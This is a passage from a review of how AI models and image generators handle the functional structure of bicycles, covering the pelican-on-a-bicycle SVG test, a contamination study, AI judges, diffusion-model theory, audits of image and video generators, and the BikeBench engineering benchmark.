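| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | Unusual but workable | No comment |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Good bicycle | Feet on the correct sides |
| GLM-5.4, 23 November | Odd bar at the front, would not steer | No comment |

Willison mentioned no fault in the bicycle or the legs in five of the nine drawings. The nine are mostly the models' best efforts, because Willison usually shows the picture from the highest setting that produced one. The comments are also quick judgements by eye that rarely mention the chain, so "good bicycle" does not mean Willison checked whether the pedals would drive the wheel.

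### Castillo's test for contamination

As the test became famous, people began to suspect that AI companies were training their models on it. That would be a form of *contamination*, which means that a model's training data includes a test or close copies of it, so a good score may reflect memory. Willison's drawings are all public, and OpenAI included a pelican on a bicycle in a video about GPT-6 Astra.

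In 2025 Willison argued that a company that cheated would get caught, because its model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI denied that OpenAI tuned its models for SVG art. Willison had spot-checked some other combinations, but Castillo (2026) tested combinations much more systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*

Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models each drew all 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each drawing from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how much sense the action made, and Castillo averaged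 the three scores.

Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, barely ahead of planes. Planes did badly partly because some models interpreted "plane" as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it.

A low rank does not rule out training on the test, since pelicans and bicycles may simply be hard to draw. Castillo therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that splits each score into several components:

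score = the lab's general level + the difficulty of the combination + the lab's extra for pelicans + its extra for bicycles + its extra for pelicans on bicycles

The three extras apply only to drawings that contain a pelican, a bicycle or both. If a lab had trained on Willison's prompt, its extra for drawings with both should be clearly above zero.

Even the largest of the seven effects, GLM-5.2's 0.35 points, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The extras for pelicans lay between −0.11 and +0.14, all well within the range expected from chance. Those for bicycles ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

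Gemini's bicycle result (p = 0.022) was the only one below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each lab, and about one in twenty will fall below that threshold by chance. A standard correction for 21 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's result is above that.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was unanimous, but this could be chance. Of all the bicycle drawings, 81% faced right, as did 78% of the pelicans and 19 of the 21 herons on bicycles. If nine in ten such drawings face right, 21 in a row will do so about 11% of the time, and there were 48 combinations in which this could happen. Details such as suns and scarves were not unusually common in the drawings of pelicans on bicycles either, whereas every flamingo on a boat had a sun.

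Castillo found little evidence of training on the prompt, and Willison (2026), in a post also called *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, agreed that the experiment found none. However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because its estimates were uncertain by an average of about 0.6 points either way. This was largely because a budget of roughly $80 allowed only three drawings per combination.

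The regression also compares each lab with the average lab, so if all seven had trained on the pelican prompt to a similar extent, their shared advantage would appear in the "difficulty of the combination" and not in any lab's extra. The low rank of pelicans on bicycles is the main evidence against this. All the models date from July 2026 or earlier, so the results do not cover the much better drawings from that autumn.

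Castillo's design cannot detect training on SVG drawing in general, or even on animals riding vehicles, because that would raise a lab's scores across the whole grid. Castillo writes that Google openly does such training, and Google is the only lab where Willison knows that staff have worked on SVG specifically. General training isn't cheating, but it would help explain why the quality of a model's pelicans is no longer a good guide to its general ability, since a lab can train a model to draw better without improving it at other things.

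### The AI judge

The judge flagged a missing or disconnected part on two thirds of the bicycle drawings, or about 112 of 168. Whether this confirms that models struggle to connect a bicycle's parts depends on what the judge was looking for. Castillo's list of what a bicycle needs consists of a seat, pedals, handlebars, a pair of matching wheels and a frame that extends to both axles. It omits the chain, and a frame that extends to both axles can prevent a bicycle from steering. Sonnet 5's drawing in Willison's test would meet the frame requirement. Conversely, a bicycle that would work might lose marks because one pedal is hidden behind the frame. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how many of the bicycles were unrideable.

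Only 5% of the bicycle drawings received a 1 or 2 for the vehicle. Most of the bicycles with a flagged fault must therefore have scored 3 or more, so the ratings probably depended more on whether the judge could recognise a bicycle than on whether its parts connected. This weakness affects the contamination test less, because that test only requires the judge to rate pelicans on bicycles by the same standard as the other combinations.

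Castillo did not check whether the judge would give the same picture the same score twice. The judge came from the same model family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested, but a general bias toward that family's style would raise the scores of all 48 of Terra's combinations, so it would not look like contamination.

*SVGEval* (2026) tested how reliably AI models judge SVG drawings. The models answered yes-or-no questions about defects correctly 69% to 89% of the time. They did worse at giving calibrated scores, with the largest errors on layout and structure. A judge that is wrong about one defect in five could misjudge many bicycle drawings, especially if it tends to see gaps that are not there.

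More precise instructions would help only if they covered the mechanism. *CANVAS* (2026) used an AI judge to score "structural coherence", meaning that lines and shapes connect or close where they should and separate parts do not merge by accident. A judge using this criterion would catch DeepSeek's floating frame but might miss the error in Sonnet 5's, whose tubes meet neatly at the wrong hub, because recognizing that error requires knowing that the front wheel turns.

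### More reasoning

A model can work out positions in its reasoning before it writes any code. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 the usual prompt at each of its five settings. The counts here are in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, and include its reasoning.

| Setting | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
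| Low | 1,998 | 24 seconds | $0.10 |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | $0.10 |
| High | 2,612 | 30 seconds | $0.13 |
| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 minutes 51 seconds | $1.83 |
| Max | 65,927 | 13 minutes 54 seconds | $3.30 |

The first three drawings looked much alike, and the model seems to have skipped reasoning for the first two. The last was the best that Willison had seen from any Anthropic model. It showed the legs clearly on either side of the frame and the feet on the pedals.

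According to a summary of its reasoning for that picture, Fable 5.1 made the helmet smaller because it would have overlapped the beak at the point (484, 84). It also moved a point on the front fork because the fork curved backward instead of forward, as it does on most bicycles. Much of the rest of the reasoning concerned decoration, such as the vents on the helmet and the edges of the feathers.

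The same trained model produced all five drawings, so its knowledge of bicycles was the same each time. If the better picture was not luck, the model had knowledge at the low setting that it did not use. Some of Lawson's participants may also have failed to use what they knew, drawing a bicycle without thinking about how the front wheel turns. Luck is hard to rule out with one drawing per setting, since a second attempt at the low setting might have come out better.

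Other models also improved with more reasoning, although the scenery often changed most. Willison reported that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 tokens at its high setting and drew a plain bird on a red bicycle. At extra high, it used 31,477 tokens and added a beach and a fish in a basket.

More reasoning does not always help. GLM-5.4 drew the bicycle that would not steer at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5.2 produced no picture at its highest setting because it spent 128,000 tokens on reasoning and reached its limit. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had done the same.

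### Letting the model look

Some of these errors should be easy to fix once a model can see its picture. In *RefineSVG*, Liu (2026) argues that small errors in position build up when a model writes thousands of pieces of code without seeing the result. Liu's system draws a copy of a given image, compares it with the original and corrects the differences. A written request for a pelican on a bicycle provides no original to compare against, so the model has to work out for itself what the picture should look like.

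Two other systems give models visual feedback. *Render-in-the-Loop* trains a model on partly finished drawings, so that it can take the current picture as input before writing the next shape. *IntroSVG* (2026) trains one model to draw, critique its drawings, and then revise the code using its own comments and scores.

In November 2025, Robert Glaser had models without such training look at their drawings and redraw them. His prompt did not mention mechanics because he wanted to see what the models would fix on their own.

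Claude Opus 4.1 added a chain from the pedals to the rear wheel, along with the ornaments. Glaser took the chain as a sign that the model understood "mechanical relationships". That may be right, but the model may also have added the chain because pictures of bicycles usually show one. Most of the other models kept their original composition and added detail. GPT-5.1 at its low setting made the sun glow, and after three rounds Glaser noted, "Bike still broken". GPT-5-Codex began with a jumble of pelican parts and made it more elaborate.

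Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best. In a follow-up by Glaser, it went through ten versions and listed what had changed in each. It improved the frame in the second version and did not list any changes to it after that. It added incorrect motion lines in the sixth and did not get them right until the tenth. It tried to add a helmet in the seventh but left it out of the code, so the helmet first appeared in the eighth.

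Glaser ran each model only once, so the differences between them may be partly luck. The trial also doesn't distinguish between two reasons a model may fail to correct a broken frame: it doesn't see the break, or it doesn't know that the frame is wrong. Separate experiments test whether models can spot such errors.

Even the best current models often still write drawing code without seeing the picture it produces. Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, does not turn SVG code into pictures for them. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which Willison had to send Gemini 4 Neon a screenshot to point out that the text on its poster did not fit its box.

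### Reading a single drawing

People share the funniest failures, so a single bad drawing is weak evidence of how often a model fails. In December 2026, people mocked Xing4.1-Preview, a model from China Telecom, for its botched animation of a pelican on a bicycle. IT之家's *中国电信高管回应大模型生成“鹈鹕骑车”视频翻车* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the manager He Zhongjiang as replying that nobody passes on the good cases. He admitted that the model was unstable at 3D animation but said that better prompts, or better software around the model, gave decent results.

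A bad drawing is stronger evidence of missing knowledge when the model keeps making the same error despite chances to correct it. If a model attaches a bicycle's frame to the front hub in most of twenty attempts, even at its highest reasoning setting and after looking at the rendered drawing, a mistake in the coordinates is an unlikely explanation. The model might still be able to explain in words why the bicycle would not steer, in which case it would have the knowledge but not use it when drawing.

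A good drawing shows that the model can turn the relations between a bicycle's parts into matching coordinates, which most models could not do in 2025. But the model might have learned the usual frame as a fixed pattern. Changing the animal on the bicycle does not test for this, because the bicycle stays the same.

Less common machines are a better test. The website *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026) shows how models drew thirty other scenes for Tom Gally, including an octopus operating a pipe organ and a giraffe assembling a grandfather clock. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes DeepSeek V3.2-Exp's steam engine from the first round as a floating brown pill with a hint of a chimney. The site doesn't score the drawings, however, and most viewers know too little about pipe organs to judge whether one would work.

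A modified bicycle, such as one that steers with its rear wheel, would be easier to check. The usual frame would be wrong because the rear wheel would need a pivot and a linkage to the handlebars, and the frame could hold the front hub directly. A model that had only memorised the standard shape would probably draw an ordinary bicycle.

Animation also makes the task harder, because the parts have to move together. The feet must follow the pedals. With the 44-tooth chainring and 16-tooth sprocket from the earlier example, the rear wheel must turn 2.75 times for each turn of the cranks. After a reader remarked that the still picture was now "a solved benchmark", Willison had Fable 5.1 animate its best pelican, which cost $1.37. Anyone with the code for such an animation can compare the speeds of the cranks and the wheel directly, without relying on a judge's impression.

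## Audits of generated pictures and videos

Image generators don't output coordinates to inspect, so researchers audit them by generating hundreds or thousands of pictures and counting the errors, either by eye or with another AI model. The way the generators are trained helps explain why some errors last longer than others.

### What training rewards

Diffusion training starts with a real picture and spoils it. A program adds random noise to every pixel, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the picture disappears. The network then estimates what noise the program added. The noisy picture is

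x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture and ε is the noise. The number a runs from nearly 1, when the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, when it is almost pure noise. If ε̂ is the network's estimate, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

loss = ‖ε − ε̂‖²

The training loss is the squared error between the added noise and the model's estimate of it, summed over all the pixels. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simple form. The generator later uses its noise estimates to make new pictures.

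Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the picture underneath, as *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows. If x̂₀ is the clean picture that the network's estimate implies, then

‖ε − ε̂‖² = a/(1 − a) · ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖²

So the loss measures how far each pixel is from its correct value. It contains no term for whether the pedals drive the wheel.

Take a greyscale picture of a bicycle, 512 pixels wide and 512 high, with brightness running from −1 to 1. The chain has an upper and a lower run, each 150 pixels long and 3 pixels thick, which makes 900 dark pixels. If the network puts the chain in the wrong place, 900 pixels are too light and another 900 are too dark. Suppose each is off by 1.6:

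1,800 × 1.6² = 4,608

4,608 ÷ 262,144 pixels ≈ 0.018 per pixel

A picture with a correct chain would have the same loss as one with the misplaced chain if it were 0.13 too bright all over, about 7% of the brightness range. This loss is for a = 0.5. When a is 0.1, the factor a/(1 − a) falls to one ninth, and the misplaced chain adds only 0.002 per pixel to the loss.

Training also gives the network few chances to learn where chains go. When little noise has been added, the chain is still visible and the network only has to leave it in place. Heavy noise hides the chain completely, and the estimate with the lowest expected error is then an average of all the pictures that might lie under the noise, with a faint smear where chains usually run.

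A misplaced chain still adds a small penalty to the loss. Most photographs of bicycles show the chain in the right place, so a network with enough capacity and data can lower its loss by learning this position. The small penalty explains how a generator can get the paint and tyres right long before the chain, but it does not show that a generator cannot learn where the chain goes.

### A mosaic of local patches

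A network that reduced this loss as far as possible on a fixed set of training pictures could only reproduce those pictures. Its best estimate would be an average of the training pictures, each weighted by how likely it is to be the one under the noise. As the noise fell, one picture would outweigh the rest, and the output would become a copy of it. Real networks can produce new pictures only because they don't reduce the loss this far.

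Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out how the limits of a convolutional network shape the pictures it generates. Such a network applies the same small filters all over a picture, so its estimate for a pixel depends only on the surrounding patch, and it treats identical patches alike wherever they are. At best, it matches each patch to patches from the training pictures. Distant regions can follow different training pictures, and the result is a mosaic whose patches are consistent with their neighbours.

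The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. An ideal network would produce only those two. A network that uses only the three-by-three patch of pixels centred on each pixel can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. This includes stripes two pixels wide, but not stripes one pixel wide.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, faces and small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured how large a patch each network used at each stage, calculated the mosaic the theory predicts from a given starting noise, and compared it with the picture the network made from the same noise. The typical match, measured by r², was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Because the theory predicts individual pictures and not just averages, this match is strong evidence that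 it describes these networks correctly.

This mechanism also explains extra limbs. The patch shrinks as the picture becomes clearer, to less than about five pixels across in the late stages. Whether a region becomes a sleeve then depends only on the few pixels around it, which don't show how many sleeves the shirt already has. The trained networks drew trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the calculated mosaics had the same faults. A sixth finger could arise in the same way, since it looks normal next to the finger beside it.

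Kamb and Ganguli's theory suggests how a generator could draw a bicycle that cannot steer, though they did not test bicycles. In every correct picture, frame tubes meet at the rear hub. If a generator copied that patch of the image to the front hub, each part of the picture would match some part of a real bicycle, but the tubes would keep the front wheel from steering.

The theory fits less well for networks with attention layers, which let any part of a picture influence any other. For one such network, trained on the small photographs, the typical match fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies. In many cases the network seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. Most large image generators now use diffusion transformers, according to *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025). These are built around attention, so the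 theory is only a partial guide to the products people use today.

Researchers also disagree about why networks rely on small patches. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* argues that this reliance comes from the training pictures, in which nearby pixels are more informative than distant ones. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, adds that networks trained on aligned faces do use distant pixels. If so, training on many side-on photographs of bicycles might lead a network to associate the pedals with the rear hub.

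In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) found that the training pictures don't fully explain what a network draws. They trained several versions of a network on the same 1,000 faces and varied how many times it shrank the picture internally, which changes how much of the picture it can process at once. The version with four shrinking steps mostly copied its training faces, the one with three drew realistic new faces, and the one with two drew distorted faces.

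### Prompt errors and structural errors

An audit can count two kinds of failure. A generator may draw something other than what the user asked for, or it may draw the right object with a structure that could not exist or work.

| Request | Picture | Follows the prompt? | Sound structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle with no wheels | An ordinary bicycle | No | Yes |
| A bicycle | A bicycle whose chain misses the rear wheel | Yes | No |
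| A clock showing 2:35 | A well-drawn clock showing 10:10 | No | Yes |

Only structural errors bear directly on functional knowledge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar distinction in *Form, function, and the giant gulf* (September 2022), asking separately whether generators make good pictures, whether the pictures match the request, and whether the generators understand the world they depict.

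Common automatic scores mix these together or leave structure out. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *TerraVis*, designed a score for structure and physical plausibility alone, which ignores the prompt. An AI model checks a picture for 18 types of violation, such as malformed objects, impossible anatomy and things that pass through each other. A violation is major if it affects something central to the picture and minor otherwise. The score is

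S = exp[−λ(major + α · minor)]

where λ sets how heavy the penalty is and α how much a minor violation counts. If both were 0.5, a picture with one major violation would score 0.61, and one with a single minor violation would score 0.78.

Fu and colleagues applied the score to five generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, and found that models that scored well on conventional measures could still make substantial structural errors. Their score also matched human ratings of plausibility better than the existing measures did. But the raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. If they knew as little about bicycles as Lawson's participants, many would have rated a bicycle with the chain round both wheels as plausible.

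### FineGRAIN

Hayes and colleagues sorted users' complaints about image generators into 27 failure modes and wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each one. Five openly available models from 2023 and 2024 produced more than 3,750 pictures, and people judged whether each picture contained the failure its prompt targeted. The table gives the percentage of pictures without that failure. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

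| Failure mode | Flux | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of objects | 93 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Shape of objects | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Anatomy | 53 | 33 | 27 | 7 | 27 |
| Cause and effect | 45 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 21 |
| Physics | 43 | 17 | 23 | 27 | 17 |
| Number of objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 27 | 51 | 40 | 31 | 24 | 21 |

In most of these failures, the model did not follow the prompt. For example, one shape prompt asks for a pyramid-shaped cloud above a circular lake. A model that draws an ordinary cloud fails this prompt, even though nothing is wrong with the cloud itself. The anatomy prompts come closer to testing structure, because a hand with six fingers is wrong whatever the user asked for.

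The physics and cause-and-effect prompts require something like a prediction. In one, the model must show what happens when a very soft ball hits a brick wall at 1,000 miles per hour. In another, it must show the immediate consequences of a chemical spill in a laboratory. Even Flux, the best of the five models, failed more than half the time. Success is also hard to interpret, since a model might draw a squashed ball because its training data included pictures of squashed balls.

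The individual percentages are imprecise because each failure mode was tested with only about 30 prompts. Flux's 43% for physics is 13 pictures out of 30, and chance alone could move it by about 18 points either way. Hayes and colleagues also chose prompts that they expected to cause trouble, so the average of 51% does not show how often Flux fails on ordinary requests.

They also tested whether AI could replace the human judges. A vision-language model answered a question about each picture, such as how many apples it showed, and an LLM compared the answer with the prompt. The LLM's verdict matched the human one 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for an earlier automatic score. The vision-language models often missed distorted anatomy, and sometimes attributed it to an optical illusion. Such models make similar mistakes with machines. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that they often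 report an essential part as visible after someone has removed it from the photograph.

### Clocks stuck at ten past ten

Advertisers usually set watches to 10:10, and image generators tend to draw that time whatever the user requests. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The prompts gave the times in digits, described where the hands should point, or combined that description with a drawing of the correct dials. Two AI models read the clocks without knowing the requested times and agreed on 96% of the dials.

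| What the prompt contained | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Not applicable | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Describing the hands did not help, but the drawing more than doubled the success rate. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 without the drawing and got all nine pictures right with it. It could therefore draw the hands at the right angles but could not work out those angles from the written request.

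OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew clocks showing every requested time from text alone, while Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max drew 10:10 every time unless they were given the drawing. In a separate test, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found 10:10 on 48% of Flux.2's clocks and 47% of those by Google's Nano Banana, though the prompts specified various times.

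A clock that shows the wrong time can still work, so most of these failures are errors in following the prompt. But a picture can also get the relation between the hands wrong. Gears connect the hands so that the minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. At 2:35, the hour hand must be seven twelfths of the way from 2 to 3. If it points exactly at 2 or 3, the clock is set wrongly or broken.

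Cazzaniga calls an hour hand on the nearest numeral a frequent drawing error but accepts it in the main count. Under a stricter count, in which such a hand would fail at 2:35 and 11:20, the success rate for times in digits falls from 34% to 19%. With the drawing, it falls only from 75% to 69%. Some of the drop comes from a tighter limit on the minute hand and a rule that both readings must meet the limits. Even so, the stricter count suggests that models often draw a plausible time without positioning the hands relative to each other as they would be on a working clock.

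### Labelled bicycles

Marcus introduced the bicycle to this debate in the same 2022 essay. He asked Stable Diffusion to sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground, and to colour orange the parts that a rider pushes with the feet. The prompts name the parts by what they do, so the model has to connect function to structure. Stable Diffusion failed, but it also failed to draw a white bicycle with green wheels, which requires no knowledge of function, so its other failures are weak evidence that it lacks functional knowledge in particular.

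Generators of that period had trouble with many kinds of complicated requests. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave OpenAI's generator 14 difficult prompts and got ten pictures for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, but none produced ten fully correct ones.

Marcus and Davis (2024) repeated some of the 2022 tests with ChatGPT in November 2024 and found only slight improvement. They explained each mistake and allowed three attempts, but ChatGPT still failed on 13 of 17 requests. In a drawing of a bicycle, it swapped the labels on the front and rear wheels, then made the drawing worse when they pointed out the mistake.

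Eight months later, Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, found a large improvement. Several of the best-known failures had disappeared:

| Request | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| A rabbit with four ears | Failed, November 2024 | Correct, July 2025 |
| A violin with no bridge | Failed, November 2024 | Correct, July 2025 |
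| A bicycle with the rolling parts labelled | Failed, November 2024 | Correct, July 2025 |
| A white bicycle with green wheels | Failed, November 2024 | Correct, July 2025 |
| A white bicycle with no wheels | Failed, September 2022 | Failed, July 2025 |
| A horse riding an astronaut | Usually failed, 2022 | Drawn by ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 |

The last success comes from a picture that Willison (2026) posted of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The generator combined the four figures correctly but wrongly gave the astronaut toes that can grip like fingers.

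ChatGPT still failed five of Davis's 18 requests in July 2025, and three of the five involved a bicycle's pedals or chain. When Davis asked for a bicycle with no wheels, the first picture had a front wheel and a broken chain. The chain was still wrong on the third attempt, and Davis concluded that "the AI has no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic". When he asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible, ChatGPT in one attempt placed them so that nobody could have pedalled.

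These failures fit the idea that generators learn functional relations later than colours and numbers of parts. But the evidence is limited, because Davis tested one system and made one series of attempts for each request. Photographs of bicycles often hide the far pedal, so the training data may also contain few pictures that show both.

Another of Davis's requests suggests that the text side of such a product can have knowledge that the image side does not use. He asked for a coffee cup with many holes, and ChatGPT drew one full of coffee. After Davis objected that the coffee would stream out, ChatGPT explained in text that it would leak and offered to add an inner lining, but the next picture had no visible lining. Because Davis had already pointed out the problem, the explanation is weaker evidence that ChatGPT had this knowledge on its own.

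Diagrams with many labels remained difficult in 2026. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, an undated post apparently from that year, Marcus examined a labelled bicycle that looked convincing at first. The rear brake label pointed to the large gear on the rear wheel, and the seatstay label pointed to what seemed to be the actual brake. Marcus thought the system had combined the usual position of a modern disc brake with a drawing of an older kind of brake.

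An advertisement that the American retailer REI posted in June 2026 showed a bicycle with a similar fault. The bicycle had both disc brakes and rim brakes, and handlebars growing out of the saddle, according to PetaPixel's *Cycling Brand is Mocked Over AI Image of Handlebars* (2026). Each kind of brake is common in photographs, but a bicycle rarely needs both. The patch theory would predict this sort of mixture, although nobody has shown that patches caused it.

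Labels can also go wrong when the drawing is right. In Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling*, GPT-5 drew a reasonable possum but got four of its five labels wrong, with the nose label pointing to a leg. The system probably failed to place the words beside the right parts, rather than lacking knowledge of what a nose is. A wrong label on a bicycle's brake may have the same cause, so it is weaker evidence about functional knowledge than a drawing of a chain that connects to nothing.

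Marcus also asked for a picture of a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, because the internet has hundreds of labelled pictures of bicycles but few like that. The rear handlebar was shaped like a saddle, and the rear derailleur, which moves the chain between gears, was inside the wheel. Marcus conceded that the average person could not draw such a bicycle either.

Marcus and Davis suggested in 2024 that a generator might check its own pictures, but thought existing models were too poor at it. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Images 2.0, released in April 2026, can double-check its output. In September, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) described OpenAI's next image model as another dramatic improvement, though some signs of AI remained.

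Image generators have also become better at drawing hands and limbs, but they still make mistakes. Marcus and Davis noted that six-fingered people had become rarer by October 2022. In March 2026, *ImagenWorld* still listed distorted human figures among the generators' recurring errors, but did not report how often they occur.

### Prettier pictures, poorer training data

Better-looking pictures are not necessarily more useful for training another system to recognise objects. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 open image generators from 2022 to 2025 to make training pictures of 200 kinds of object. They trained a separate network on each generator's pictures alone, then tested it on real photographs. Networks trained on the newer generators' pictures tended to do worse, although those generators followed prompts better.

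Adamkiewicz and colleagues traced this to differences in texture and a lack of variety, rather than to newer generators drawing objects less accurately. They trained some networks on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its colour and texture, and others on tiny patches, which keep texture but lose the overall shape. The gap between generated and real pictures was much smaller for shape than for texture. The newer generators also produced attractive pictures that lacked much of the variety in real photographs.

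The study therefore concerns surface features more than functional knowledge. A network can recognise a bicycle from its two wheels, so a generator that always left out the chain might score almost as well on this test as one that included it.

### Moving parts in video

A video can show a functional error that no single frame reveals. In *Spinal Tap meets John Malkovich*, Marcus describes a clip by the AI system Grok in which a musical instrument's tuners appear and disappear. Any one frame might have passed as a picture of an instrument.

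Research on simple motion suggests why such errors occur. For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of moving and colliding shapes. The models predicted motion almost perfectly when sizes and speeds were similar to those in training, but failed outside that range. They seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general law, and they gave more weight to an object's colour than to its speed or shape.

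In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test that compares generated video with real film. They filmed 66 physical events from three angles, twice each, for a total of 396 clips. A model received the start of an event and had to generate what came next. The score measures how closely the generated clip matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. A score of 100 means that the generated clip is as close to the film as a second take of the same event. The best model scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic-looking clips but had the lowest score.

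Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show how well current video generators do. Still, the gap between realism and physical accuracy means that a convincing clip, even from a later model, is not enough to show that the model can predict motion.

An auditor could check a generated video of a bicycle the same way as an animation written in code, by counting the rear wheel's turns for each turn of the pedals (2.75 in the earlier example). The upper run of the chain should also move forward while the rider pedals. If the pedals turn forward while the bicycle stands still on the road, the chain is not driving the wheel.

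Spokes are a poor guide to a bicycle wheel's speed, even in real film. Suppose the rider turns the pedals once a second, the rear wheel turns 2.75 times as fast, and the camera takes 24 frames a second. Between frames, the wheel turns 41.25 degrees, which is 3⅔ gaps between spokes if it has 32 evenly spaced spokes. Since the spokes look alike, the wheel seems to creep backwards by a third of a gap. If a model were trained on such film, its training data would show wheels apparently turning the wrong way on working bicycles. An auditor should instead follow something that occurs only once on the wheel, such as the tyre valve, and compare its number of turns with that of the pedals.

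## Engineering checks on generated designs

If a bicycle design consists of exact dimensions, a computer can calculate whether the tubes meet, how much load the frame can carry and whether the rider can reach the pedals, so nobody has to judge these by eye. Such checks also cover details that a picture doesn't show, such as the thickness of a tube's wall, but they test only the rules that somebody has thought to write down.

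### BikeBench

Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues (2025) built *BikeBench* to test whether generative models can design bicycles that meet engineering requirements. A model describes each bicycle with 64 values, such as the length of the down tube, the angle of the head tube, the frame's material and the number of chainrings. The benchmark then calculates 50 scores. Forty are constraints, which a design must meet, and each breach is a *constraint violation*. The other ten are objectives, such as low weight, which a design should achieve as far as possible.

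| Area | Constraints | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 32 | 0 |
| Strength, stiffness and weight | 2 | 4 |
| Fit to the rider | 6 | 3 |
| Air resistance | 0 | 1 |
| How easy the bicycle looks to use | 0 | 1 |
| Match to the requested appearance | 0 | 1 |

The geometric checks catch parts that overlap, miss each other or could not exist. Suppose a design puts the joint between the down tube and the head tube 445 mm above the crank axle, where the down tube starts. The down tube is then the longest side of a right-angled triangle, whose other sides are that height and the horizontal distance from the axle to the joint. For a down tube 620 mm long, the horizontal distance is

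√(620² − 445²) ≈ 432 mm

If the model had made the down tube 430 mm long, the number under the root would be negative:

430² − 445² = −13,125

No triangle has these sides, because even a vertical tube would end 15 mm below the joint. An SVG drawing can't contain this error, because a line in SVG is defined by its two endpoints and has no separate length.

The strength checks rest on simulated loads. For *FRAMED*, an earlier collection of bicycle frames, Regenwetter, Weaver and Ahmed (2022) used a program that divides a 3D model of each frame into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. In the riding test, the head tube stays fixed while 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms, push the crank axle down and the same force pushes the rear hub up. In the one-pedal test, the downward force acts 7 centimetres to one side, so it also twists the frame:

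2,000 N × 0.07 m = 140 newton-metres

The *safety factor* is the stress at which the metal bends permanently, divided by the highest stress in the frame. The aluminium in FRAMED bends permanently at 275 megapascals, so a frame with a peak stress of 250 megapascals has a safety factor of 1.1. That meets FRAMED's threshold of 1 but not BikeBench's threshold of 1.5. FRAMED's example of a typical, fairly well-designed road frame has safety factors of 1.3 and 1.1, so it would fail both of BikeBench's strength checks.

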